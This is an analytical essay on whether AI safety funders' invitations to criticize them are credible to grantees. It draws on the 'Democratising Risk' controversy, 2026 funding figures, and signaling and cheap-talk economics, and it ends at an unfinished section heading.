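# The Credibility of AI Safety Grantmakers' Invitations to Criticize Them

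## AI safety funders and the fear of criticizing them

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. Philanthropy pays for much of it. The money usually starts with a donor, a wealthy person or foundation, and passes through a grantmaker, an organization that chooses or recommends grants, to a grantee, the researcher or organization that spends it. Grantmakers in this field often say they welcome criticism, but a funder that punished its critics could say the same. Economists call such a message cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. A grantee deciding whether to publish something unflattering about a funder needs better evidence that criticism is welcome.

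The worry is retaliation, meaning a worse funding decision or other harm that happens because someone criticized the funder. A December 2021 argument that began with a paper not mainly about funders shows how this worry works in practice.

### The "Democratising Risk" dispute

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp studied existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Their paper, "Democratising Risk", argued that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method and relied too heavily on one outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach. It challenged some of the leading thinkers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and whose donors funded much of the field.

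Cremer's post announcing the paper was largely about how hard it had been to publish. The published text was version 28. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because the authors expected them to be sceptical. The authors lost friends, collaborators and mentors in the process. Some reviewers told them the critique was invalid because the community already welcomed criticism. By Cremer's account, the same people then tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars privately warned the authors that criticizing central figures could leave people unable to get money from effective altruist sources such as Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

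The authors added that they did not know whether the fear was warranted, and they accused no funder of punishing anyone. They objected to the fear itself, for which they had some evidence. Some people privately thanked them for a paper they would not have dared to write themselves, and others agreed with the arguments but asked not to be named in it.

An early commenter was sorry to hear about the episode and promised to consider funding in-depth "red team" work, meaning a deliberate search for faults. The commenter gave a contact address and a deadline of the end of January. This went further than a general welcome, but the offer covered the ideas of effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly to what we should do now) and the practical conclusions people draw from them. It did not mention criticism of how funders behave.

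The fullest defence of Open Philanthropy came from a commenter who disclosed at the top that they were due to start work there on January 3. They had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and had heard many private conversations among leaders and large funders. They had looked for a documented case of retaliation and found none. Accusations of this kind, they wrote, always seemed to end vaguely, without names or documents. Another critic had claimed to have spent months gathering reports of censorship. The resulting article's section on censorship contained one actual incident, a Facebook post that a moderator deleted in 2013.

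The commenter also found it inconceivable that one paper would end Open Philanthropy's funding of the Future of Humanity Institute, where one of the authors worked, since the institute had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of new grants. Open Philanthropy had funded dozens of other AI organizations, with probably hundreds of scholars among them, and the commenter thought some of those scholars had surely written things that ran against its agenda. The other author's employer, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, did not appear in the grants database, so Open Philanthropy had no funding there to cut.

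The grants to the Future of Humanity Institute are decent evidence against the crudest fear, that a funder would blacklist a whole institute over one author. They are weaker evidence about how the author would be treated, since an institute can keep its money while one of its researchers is denied the next fellowship or job. The lack of recorded grants to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk fits retaliation as well as it fits lack of interest, because a funder can also retaliate by never starting to fund someone. The lack of clear evidence of retaliation is also hard to interpret, because if people who expect punishment keep quiet, a funder that would punish them has nobody to punish. The commenter conceded part of this, admitting to being more trusting than most people and allowing that things might happen in private.

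Cremer largely agreed in reply. The authors had pressed the worried scholars for evidence and found their reasons unconvincing, and Cremer's own experience with people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite of what those scholars feared. But people with influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs had believed in the danger and acted on it. Open Philanthropy might be behaving well while researchers further down the hierarchy did harm by assuming that it would not. Cremer asked how anyone could prevent that, and nobody in the thread really answered.

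An intermediary is a senior researcher, employer or regrantor (someone who hands out a budget on a funder's behalf) who passes on to a junior researcher a belief about what the funder will punish. The junior researcher may never deal with the funder directly. If they are told to drop a paper, they cannot tell whether the funder would in fact retaliate or the intermediary wrongly thinks so.

Another commenter, using an invented story about a different charity, suggested that a manager who doubts a researcher's work may find it easier to blame the funder than to admit those doubts. The commenter offered no evidence that this had happened to the authors, and a different commenter attacked the story as veiled character assassination. Still, the general mechanism is plausible, and it would produce warnings about funders that funders could not stop by changing their own behavior.

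Commenters had several ideas for what to do:

- **A statement of equal terms.** Someone first suggested that Open Philanthropy declare its willingness to fund good work it disagrees with. Another commenter objected that this could mean paying for work toward goals the funder thinks unimportant or harmful, and proposed something narrower: grantmakers should say that they will consider applicants on equal terms even if those applicants have criticized them in public.
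- **A fixed share for critical work.** If research in some area gets a certain sum, the funder would set aside a percentage of that sum for work critical of it. The commenter who proposed this saw the difficulty, which is that in science it can be hard to say which work is critical and which simply builds on what came before.
- **More independent funders**, including ones willing to pay for work that attacks other funders.

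Others mentioned tenure, an anonymous survey to find out what researchers think but dare not say, and small grants with little scrutiny attached.

The amendment to the first proposal is the most useful part of the thread because it separates tolerance from agreement. Under the amendment, a funder is tolerant if a grantee's criticism doesn't change its later decisions about that grantee, except through what the criticism shows about the quality of the grantee's work. A tolerant funder can still reject a critic's project because it is weak.

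### Who pays for AI safety in 2026

How much a grantee has to fear from criticizing a funder depends partly on how many other funders they could turn to. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest kept by a small funding platform, gives these figures for the largest sources of funding as of November 1.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
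| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |

Seven smaller funders add about $138 million to the 2026 column. Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. At face value, Coefficient's share of the 2026 total is about 54 percent, down from around 70 percent in 2025.

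The field seems to have moved toward offering grantees real alternatives, but somewhat less than these figures suggest. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and the foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Without that money, Coefficient's share goes back up to 62 percent. The donors also overlap. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are Coefficient's main funders, through their foundation Good Ventures. In 2026 Moskovitz also became a second donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which until then had distributed Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money. According to Manifund, Moskovitz's part of the fund's main round is $29 million out of $63 million. A grantee who offended him personally could therefore hurt their chances with two of the funders in the table.

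Coefficient's own figures are similar. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. (Manifund's $409 million for 2025 comes from adding up two funds' public grant lists, which cover a somewhat different range of work.) Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, from malaria to farm animals, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Roughly four-fifths of the money therefore still came from the couple who fund Good Ventures.

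Funding cuts by Good Ventures give a rough idea of what happens to organizations that lose a funder of its size. Around the turn of 2025, Benjamin Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, which he noted had recently stopped funding several categories of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. Organizations in the affected categories could reach perhaps a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and in one Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round they faced a bar an estimated 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did. The cuts were not retaliation, since they fell on kinds of work rather than on critics, and Good Ventures later reopened some of these areas to funding.

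Organizations that Good Ventures supports often get around 80 percent of their funding from it. If a group with a $1 million budget sees a 5 percent chance of losing a funder over a critical post, its expected loss is $10,000 when that funder supplies $200,000 and $40,000 when it supplies $800,000. Even that understates the difference, because a group that loses a fifth of its budget cuts a position, while one that loses four-fifths probably closes. The call for more independent funders therefore differs from the other ideas in the thread, because it would help even a grantee who believes nothing the funder says.

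The sums at stake can be very large. Coefficient's staff recommended a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, on top of earlier grants that year. Any group with a renewal that large ahead of it has an obvious reason to be careful about criticizing its funder, though nothing suggests that Epoch withholds criticism.

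Coefficient Giving's grantmaking process probably adds to the unease, though without ill intent. It finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications, so a critic who has fallen out of favor may never hear from anyone. It also expects to keep rejecting many proposals, even good ones, which makes a rejection hard to interpret. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This gets money out faster, but it also means one annoyed person can have a lot of influence.

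More donors are coming. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has gone public and pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If much of that reaches AI safety, Coefficient's share of the funding will shrink. But the new donors' money may not be independent of the old donors'. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends on AI, so that a crash in the value of AI companies would hurt old and new donors together. A grantee who had alienated one funder could then find the others unable to help.

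### Four targets of criticism

A funder may tolerate some kinds of criticism and not others, but people tend to talk about "criticizing the funder" as if it were one act. It helps to ask what the critic is attacking.

A critic may attack the funder's beliefs about AI, such as how soon powerful systems will arrive, which dangers matter most, and whether technical research can deal with them. "Democratising Risk" was mostly criticism of this sort, and so is most of the dissent the Open Philanthropy commenter had in mind when pointing to hundreds of funded scholars. Such criticism is probably the easiest to tolerate, because grantmakers disagree about these things among themselves. In the Coefficient Giving letter, the chief executive, Alexander Berger, admits that people who expected powerful AI soon had predicted its progress much better than he had. Retaliation for this kind of criticism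 is also the hardest to tell from honest judgment, because a funder that thinks a researcher is wrong about AI has an ordinary reason to expect less from the researcher's next project.

Criticism of grant decisions is more personal, since the people who made the decisions will often make the next ones. A policy advocate whose group had depended on AI safety donors published a long attack on the field's grantmaking, arguing that the major funders judge most AI governance proposals without any formal criteria. The advocate sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders a week before publication, and several people replied with useful corrections. The exchange was civil, but we can learn little from it about what happens when the critic next applies for money.

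Critics can also object to the funder's conduct, including its honesty, its conflicts of interest, and its treatment of applicants. They are then alleging wrongdoing and not just a mistake, which can do much more damage to the funder's reputation. For instance, Coefficient has started investing in for-profit AI companies. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures will by default give the resulting equity to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its AI policy funding independent of any financial interest. Someone who argued that this arrangement fails to remove the conflict would be criticizing conduct. A grantee who has suffered retaliation is in an awkward position, because accusing the funder of it is also a criticism of conduct.

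The last target of criticism is the donor's own politics, character or business. A program officer may tolerate such an attack when the donor would not, and the officer may or may not be able to promise anything on the donor's behalf. Funders in this field sometimes act on what people say in public. Manifund records that on October 3, 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth over public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The fund cited its values, not criticism of itself or its donors, so the case doesn't prove retaliation, but it does show that a recommendation can be withdrawn over public statements within days of its announcement.

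As people whose wealth comes from Anthropic start donating, safety researchers may find it hard to avoid criticizing a donor. A researcher whose results embarrass Anthropic is criticizing the source of those donors' wealth, even if the researcher wasn't thinking about them.

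## When a signal should be believed

A grantee cannot directly observe whether a funder tolerates criticism, so it has to guess from the funder's words and actions how publishing something unwelcome would affect its next grant. Employers face a similar problem with job applicants, whose ability they have to infer from a résumé. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1970s, and most of their findings apply to funders.

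### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who cannot tell able workers, who produce 2 units of value, from less able workers, who produce 1. Education makes nobody more productive in this example, but it is easier for able workers, so *y* units cost them only *y*/2, while the same amount costs less able workers *y*. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some bar, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else.

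Reaching the bar, *y*\*, raises a worker's wage by 1. A less able worker therefore won't get the education if *y*\* is more than 1, and an able worker will if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. Any bar between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly. At a bar of 1.5, for instance, a less able worker would end up with 0.5 after costs if they got the education and 1 if they didn't, while an able worker who got it would end up with 1.25.

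Economists call an outcome separating when only one type sends the signal, so an observer can infer the sender's type. In a pooling outcome, both types send the signal, so it doesn't help the observer tell them apart.

Funders may be tolerant or intolerant of criticism, but both types would like a reputation for tolerance, which brings better applicants and good press. A signal separates the two types if the drawbacks of sending it outweigh the benefits of that reputation for an intolerant funder but not for a tolerant one.

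The condition concerns the difference between the two costs, not their size. In Spence's model, suppose half the workers are less able, the education requirement is only 0.4, and the employer pays the average wage of 1.5 to anyone who meets it and 1 to anyone who doesn't. A less able worker who gets the education nets 1.1, and an able one nets 1.3. Both do better than the 1 they would get without it, so everybody gets the education and the employer learns nothing from it. This can happen even when education costs both kinds of worker the same. Spence concluded that a job can have a stable entry requirement that conveys no information.

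A funder could spend $200,000 on consultants to run a "listening tour" of its grantees. Although expensive, the tour would be poor evidence of whether the funder tolerates criticism, because an intolerant funder can pay the consultants as easily as a tolerant one can.

When a funder makes a modest grant to someone who has publicly called it dishonest, the signaling cost is whatever the funder thinks it loses by backing this project over the next best one, plus the unpleasantness of paying a person who insulted it and the risk that the person will do it again on the funder's money. The grant money itself isn't really a cost, since the funder would have given it to somebody. The unpleasantness and the risk weigh much more on an intolerant funder than on a tolerant one. Spence counted psychic costs as signaling costs, and here they are probably most of the difference between the two types.

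A signal must be harder for some senders to give than for others, but that difference doesn't guarantee a usable signal. In Spence's model, education fails to sort workers by ability if they can get only 1 or 3 units of it, because 1 unit is too little to deter the less able and 3 units is more than the able will take on. Funders' options have similar gaps. Any funder can easily thank a critic in public, while giving a hostile critic a large program to run might be too much even for a very tolerant funder.

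Spence also noted that a characteristic may work as a signal for some kinds of job and not for others. Similarly, a funder's behavior may signal openness to some kinds of criticism and not to others. Paying people who disagree with it about when powerful AI will arrive is little evidence of how a funder would treat someone who accused it of a conflict of interest.

### The arithmetic for a grantee

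Real signals rarely distinguish perfectly between tolerant and intolerant funders. Many tolerant funders will never come across a harsh critic with a project worth funding, and an intolerant funder will occasionally back a critic by accident or for show. So a grantee needs a way to interpret signals that both types send, but at different rates.

The usual way to weigh a signal is by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is from a tolerant funder than from an intolerant one. The grantee multiplies its prior odds that the funder is tolerant by this ratio to get its updated odds.

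The figures in this example are invented. A grantee thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its funder is tolerant of criticism, or odds of 1.5 to 1. It believes that 95 percent of tolerant funders and 85 percent of intolerant ones publicly invite criticism, and that 30 percent of tolerant funders and 5 percent of intolerant ones have made a grant to a harsh public critic. An intolerant funder retaliates half the time, and retaliation would cost the grantee $400,000. The expected cost of criticizing the funder is the chance that the funder is intolerant, times one half, times $400,000.

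| What the grantee observes | Rate among tolerant funders | Rate among intolerant funders | Likelihood ratio | Chance the funder is tolerant | Expected cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | | 0.60 | $80,000 |
| An invitation to criticize | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 0.63 | $75,000 |
| No invitation | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 0.33 | $133,000 |
| A grant to a harsh critic | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.90 | $20,000 |
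| No such grant | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 0.53 | $95,000 |

Each row starts from the same 60 percent. The invitation lowers the expected cost of speaking by about $5,000, and the grant lowers it by $60,000. Roughly sixteen invitations would match the one grant if each were new evidence. In practice, a funder that has invited criticism once will keep doing so whatever its type, so the second invitation adds almost no evidence.

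The relative strength of these signals reverses when they are missing. A funder looks much worse if it doesn't invite criticism, but only slightly worse if it has never funded a harsh critic. This may be why invitations are worth issuing. An intolerant funder gains little by sending one but would stand out if it didn't, much like the worker in Spence's example who buys useless education because everyone else has it.

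The decision rule that follows is simple. The grantee should publish if the good it expects from publishing, valued in dollars however it likes, is larger than

(1 − *p*) × *r* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the funder is tolerant, *r* is the chance that an intolerant funder retaliates, and *L* is the loss if it does. If the grantee values publication at $50,000, the invitation leaves it silent and the grant gets it to speak.

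The rule only prices retaliation. The grantee should count separately any harm that careless criticism would do to its reputation for good work.

The 5 percent figure is the weak point, because the result depends heavily on it and nobody has good data on how often intolerant funders give money to harsh critics. If the true figure were 15 percent, perhaps because such grants make good publicity, the likelihood ratio would drop from 6 to 2, the chance of tolerance would be 75 percent, and the expected cost of speaking would be $50,000. The grantee's initial estimate also matters. Even with a ratio of 6, a grantee who initially put the chance of tolerance at 30 percent would raise it only to 72 percent after seeing the grant, for an expected cost of $56,000. Grantees with different initial estimates can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence and reach opposite decisions about publishing.

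Experience often can't correct a belief that starts out too pessimistic. Spence pointed out that an employer's mistaken belief can survive indefinitely if it keeps the people who would disprove it out of the market. A grantee who is sure that critics get punished stays silent, and so never finds out how the funder would have reacted.

### When talk is enough

The invitation in the example was weak evidence because both types of funder send it. Talk isn't always this weak, however. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argued that economists who dismiss cheap talk altogether are confused. A message may take no money or effort to send, but people act on it, and if a misled listener would do something that hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth.

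In Farrell and Rabin's main example, a company called Rayco is deciding which of two jobs to give Sally. In one version, Sally would prefer the demanding job if she is able and the easy job if she is less able, and Rayco wants the same match. Sally can simply tell Rayco how able she is, because a lie would get her the job she likes less. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signaling, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. In another version, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless of her ability. She would claim high ability whether or not she had it, so Rayco learns nothing by asking.

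Listeners can always treat all talk as noise, and if they do, speakers may as well talk nonsense. Farrell and Rabin find this "babbling" outcome absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that sensible listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

The answer for a funder depends on who else is listening. Suppose that nobody but the grantee hears the invitation. An intolerant funder dislikes criticism, so it would rather the grantee thought criticism was dangerous, and it has no reason to invite any. A tolerant funder that wants the criticism does. In private, then, an invitation to criticize comes close to being self-signaling, and a grantee could mostly take it at face value. (The exception is a funder that wants to find out who its critics are.)

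But funders usually issue these invitations in public, where donors, job candidates and journalists hear them too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that extra criticism makes an intolerant funder worse off by 1 unit and a reputation for openness makes it better off by 2. It will then invite criticism even if grantees offer it. It does better still if outsiders believe the invitation and grantees don't, because it then gets the reputation without the criticism. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about company hierarchies, describes a boss in this position, who wants superiors to think he seeks independent opinions while he quietly squashes dissent. A grantmaker with a donor above it could have a similar motive.

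Public invitations fail the test mainly because of the outside audience, so a program officer who privately asks one grantee to thoroughly criticize a draft strategy gives somewhat better evidence than the same request on a website would. But if the officer goes back on a private request, nobody else will know.

An invitation is also partly a promise about what the funder will do later, and Farrell and Rabin have a further test for promises. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry it out. If Susan wants to eat with Roberto and tells him which restaurant she is going to, his believing her gives her a reason to go there. Being believed gives an intolerant funder no such reason to tolerate criticism. When the grantee publishes, the funder is as annoyed as it would have been without the invitation, and having invited criticism doesn't make punishing the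 critic any less attractive unless someone is in a position to notice.

All this assumes that people lie whenever it benefits them. Farrell and Rabin admit that people lie less than the theory predicts, and cite bargaining experiments in which subjects who could talk to each other gained more from trading than the theoretical maximum for selfish players. Some program officers surely would feel bad about inviting criticism and then punishing it. A grantee who knows the officer personally may reasonably give the invitation more weight than the figures of 95 and 85 imply.

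Funders also don't come in just two types. Most are presumably somewhere in the middle, able to take some criticism but less than they would like people to think. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed this kind of case, where the speaker's interests and the listener's partly overlap. They showed that the speaker can still convey something, but only in a coarse way, by indicating which of several ranges the truth falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

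Suppose funders' tolerance of criticism is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each funder wants grantees to think it 0.1 more tolerant than it is. If grantees took exact claims at face value, every funder would overstate its tolerance by 0.1. Grantees would learn to subtract 0.1, funders would then add 0.2, and exact claims would soon mean nothing.

Two vague statements can still carry information, though. Funders with a tolerance below 0.3 say "tread carefully" and those above it say "say anything you like." Grantees assume an average tolerance of 0.15 when they hear the first statement and 0.65 when they hear the second. A funder at 0.25 would like grantees to think it is at 0.35. It could claim to be in the upper group, but then grantees would assume 0.65 and send it far more criticism than it could tolerate, so it tells the truth. If funders wanted to exaggerate by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the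 dividing line would fall to 0.1 and nearly all of them would say the same thing. At 0.25 or more, there is no dividing line and the statements carry no information.

Grantees should pay more attention to statements that not every funder would make. For example, a funder might welcome disagreement about its research priorities but ask grantees to raise complaints about staff privately. Admitting this limit is less flattering to the funder than a blanket welcome and more believable, at least as a guide to which criticism is risky.

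### Credibility built over time

Spence modeled workers who look for a job once or only a few times, and left out people who are in the market often enough to build a reputation for honest signaling. A large AI safety funder can clearly build such a reputation, because it makes decisions about the same few hundred people year after year, and those people talk to one another.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. In its models, people can show that they are reliable only through their actions, and they become credible by repeatedly being accurate or useful. Credibility built this way can support long relationships without a binding contract, which is roughly what a grantee has with a funder that renews its grant every year or two. A funder's record of treating ten critics fairly is better evidence than any statement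 it could make.

Sobel also described when people benefit from exploiting a good reputation. Someone with bad motives may behave well for a long time so that people will trust them when the stakes are high. A funder's record with mild critics therefore gives grantees only weak evidence of how it would respond to a serious accusation. Even an intolerant funder can easily put up with a blog post about grant sizes, and doing so helps it keep a good reputation for when someone accuses its leaders of dishonesty.

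A later model in *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) helps show when people will try to build a reputation. In it, an adviser who may be secretly biased advises on two decisions in a row. When the second decision matters ten times as much to the biased adviser as the first, the adviser gives some honest advice early on to gain trust, mostly when the adviser's reputation is middling. If the reputation is very good or very bad, one more statement hardly changes it, so the biased adviser mostly pushes the preferred option. When the two decisions matter equally, the biased adviser makes no attempt to be honest.

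If funders behave similarly, those the field hasn't yet made up its mind about have the strongest incentive to treat critics well. If a widely admired funder retaliated once, people might attribute it to bad luck. The analogy is fairly loose, since Morris's adviser gives advice and a funder gives money, but it suggests that a funder's good reputation protects the next critic less than one might think.

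Concern for its reputation also deters a funder only from conduct that other people can see. People may suspect retaliation if a funder publicly cancels a critic's grant, but funders turn down many good applications without giving reasons, so nobody can tell whether the critic's next application was rejected in retaliation. Most retaliation would probably be hidden in this way, so a long clean record should reassure a grantee mostly about open punishment.

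### When the funder really wants the truth

The problems discussed so far arise because funders may be insincere. But even if a grantee is certain that its funder is tolerant and wants honest advice, the funder may not get it.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced one cause of employees' deference to how bosses judge work they can't measure objectively. In the model, as Overcoming Bias describes it, a boss wants to know some number, such as the best setting for a design. The boss has a rough estimate, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward effort only by checking how close the employee's estimate is to the boss's own. This works reasonably well until the employee finds out what the boss thinks. The employee then does better by shading the estimate toward the boss's view, and the boss hears that view repeated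 back.

Prendergast's boss isn't vain or vindictive. The pressure to agree comes from the boss's entirely sensible wish to make employees work hard.

Much of AI safety seems to fit this description. If a researcher argues that a funder's favorite research program won't help with future systems, it may be years before anyone can check, and the next grant decision will come first. A program officer has to judge the argument by whether it seems sensible, and people usually find an argument sensible when they already agree with its conclusion. For example, a researcher might think a program has a 10 percent chance of working and know that the officer would say 50. Writing "perhaps 30" makes the researcher look thoughtful, while writing "10" may make them look as if they haven't understood the program.

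Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest. The nearest equivalent for a funder would be long grants whose renewal doesn't depend on one officer's opinion of the grantee's judgment. Such grants would leave the funder less able to reward good work.

Overcoming Bias raises a good objection to the model, which predicts that bosses will hide their opinions for as long as possible, whereas real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions well known. Funders in this field also publish their views at length. This openness helps applicants understand what a funder is looking for, but under the model it also makes the funder's opinions easier to echo. A commenter on the post doubted that yes-men are common, having worked in places where disagreeing with management was fashionable and engineers liked to look cleverer than their bosses.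 Parts of the AI safety world are like that too, and the pressure there may be toward showy disagreement on points that don't much matter to the funder.

Morris's model gives a different cause. The funder is judging the grantee's motives, whereas in Prendergast's account it is judging the quality of the grantee's work. Morris began with a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action, which racists also oppose, is a poor remedy for racism. If the social scientist gives honest advice, the policy maker will suspect racism and discount their advice on other subjects. The social scientist may therefore lie just to stay useful.

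The equivalent for a grantee is telling a funder that one of its main programs is failing. Some people who say this have a grudge or want the money for their own field, and would say it whether or not it was true. Suppose the funder thinks half its advisers are honest and half are hostile. Honest advisers judge the program correctly three times out of four and report what they think, while hostile ones always say it is failing. The funder initially considers success and failure equally likely.

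Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives these results:

- An adviser who says that the program is fine is certainly honest, so the funder's confidence in them goes from 50 percent to 100 percent, even if the program later fails.
- An adviser who says that it is failing, and is right, drops to 43 percent.
- An adviser who says that it is failing, and is wrong, drops to 20 percent.

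In the middle case, the funder trusts the critic less than before, even though the critic told the truth and events proved the critic right. This happens because hostile advisers call every program failing and so are correct about every failure, while honest advisers miss a quarter of them. Morris proved that in any outcome of this model where advice conveys information, the unwelcome message lowers the adviser's reputation whether or not it turns out to be true.

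Whether the honest adviser then lies depends on how much later decisions matter. With the numbers above, an adviser who cares only about the quality of the funder's decisions does best to be honest until later decisions matter about twelve times as much as the present one, which is quite a high threshold. But a grantee whose salary depends on the funder's good opinion has far more to lose from being taken for an enemy, and will start shading the truth when later decisions matter much less than that.

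If honest advisers care enough about their reputations, they will praise the program whatever they believe, and the funder will learn nothing from anyone. Strengthening honest advisers' desire to prove their honesty makes this worse.

A funder can retaliate against a critic without holding a grudge. It may draw correct conclusions from what it sees, come to doubt the critic's motives, and give the critic a smaller grant as a result. The critic has then lost money for criticizing the funder, not because the work was poor. That counts as retaliation under the definition of tolerance used here, even though the people responsible would be puzzled to hear it. A program officer's honest belief that "we never punish critics" is therefore weaker evidence of tolerance than it sounds.

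The model depends on the funder knowing which way its advisers are biased, which isn't obvious in grantmaking. Grantees have a reason to flatter the people who pay them. If funders worry mostly about flatterers, praise is suspicious, and a grantee can gain credibility by finding fault. If they worry about both flatterers and enemies, then according to Morris advice can still be honest when there are only two possible messages, but with a wider range people choose moderate ones. The safest message is then broadly positive feedback with a few constructive suggestions, so a funder that receives a lot of it can't conclude that its programs are broadly good with a few flaws.

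Anonymity would remove the pressure to lie, because a funder that doesn't know who spoke can't revise its opinion of them. But in Morris's analysis, concern for reputation also makes biased advisers moderate what they say, and signed advice lets the listener learn over time whom to trust. An anonymous comment box loses both benefits, so the funder could end up better or worse informed, depending on the size of these effects.

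Proof is a better remedy when the grantee has it. Morris's result applies to soft information, meaning expert judgment that nobody else can check. If advisers can show afterward what they saw, concern for their reputation encourages them to tell the truth. A grantee with emails showing that a funder ignored its own conflict-of-interest policy is in a stronger position than one who thinks the funder's strategy is wrong, at least if the funder's only doubt is about the grantee's motives. If the funder is intolerant of criticism, the emails might make things worse.

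## Statements that criticism is welcome

A funder that invites criticism is saying it wants to hear what people think it is doing wrong. A promise not to hold criticism against grantees goes further, because it commits the funder to judging a critic's next application as if the criticism had never happened. A funder can honor the invitation by reading every complaint and thanking the people who sent them, and then quietly turn down their renewals. Grantees who are invited to criticize a funder may assume it has also promised not to penalize them.

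Open Philanthropy published a detailed invitation in 2018 and came close to making a promise in 2023.

### Open Philanthropy's advice to its staff

The invitation comes from Levine (2018), *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, internal advice to program officers that Open Philanthropy made public on March 30, 2018. Levine admitted that the organization got little pushback by default, and worried that it was making mistakes other people could see but didn't want to mention. Potential grantees often feared that criticism would put their funding at risk. If an officer remarked that some activity would be good, a grantee would occasionally submit a major proposal to do it, even when the grantee knew more about the subject and thought it was a bad idea. Nobody had threatened these grantees, so they look more like Prendergast's yes-men than like people who feared revenge.

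Levine listed six things officers could do about the lack of pushback. Most of them would be easy for an intolerant funder to copy.

| Advice to officers | Could an intolerant funder copy it cheaply? |
|---|---|
| Build trusting relationships with leaders in the field | Partly. It takes years, but funders want good relations with these people anyway |
| Show that criticism is welcome, and make some tangible change in response when possible | The words, yes. The changes, only if they are small |
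| Use prompts that draw out complaints | Yes |
| Volunteer valid criticisms of Open Philanthropy | Yes, by choosing mild ones |
| Talk to blunt people, people too powerful to care, and other funders | Yes |
| Survey grantees from time to time, allowing or requiring anonymity | Yes |

The list is therefore weak evidence of tolerance. But Levine mainly wanted to get information from grantees, and some of these methods can do that without increasing anyone's trust in the funder. One suggestion was to ask what *other people* might not like about Open Philanthropy's work, which lets grantees present their own complaints as someone else's. Another was to ask for criticism and add, "I know there must be something," which makes it awkward to offer none.

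Talking to people who are too powerful to care what the funder thinks also works, whatever the funder is like. Unfortunately, they may not know much about the problems of people who have something to lose. A tenured professor can explain why a research strategy is wrong but probably can't say what it's like to run a three-person organization while waiting four months for a renewal.

Tangible changes are the best evidence on the list, but their strength depends on what changes. If a grantee complains about a tedious reporting form and the funder drops it, the grantee learns that somebody read the complaint and acted on it. Even a funder intolerant of criticism would drop the form, since nobody's pride depends on it. Such a funder would be much less likely to change something after a complaint that embarrassed one of its leaders.

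In a comment preserved in an older copy of the post on Open Philanthropy's website, a reader named Ben suggested that the funder give extra money to the grantees who had most changed its mind and keep a public list of these awards. This would be harder to fake than a statement that criticism is welcome. Open Philanthropy could then tell new grantees, for example, that it had once funded a group for six months despite disliking its work, because only that group had warned it about a big mistake. A staff member replied that such rewards could take a fair amount of work to get right, and that Open Philanthropy welcomed criticism of its strategy but was often looking for smaller feedback about how its processes affected grantees. The reply matters to grantees reading the invitation because feedback about processes is among the easiest kinds for a funder to take.

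Another part of the advice probably makes it harder for grantees to know what officers think. To avoid raising false hopes, officers often had to withhold how interested they were in a project. Levine wanted them to be open about doing this, but a grantee who criticizes the funder and then finds the officer reserved still can't tell whether the officer is annoyed or following policy.

Coefficient Giving keeps the post online with a note that some of its content may be outdated, so a grantee in 2026 can't assume that officers still follow it.

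### The "Doing EA Better" exchange

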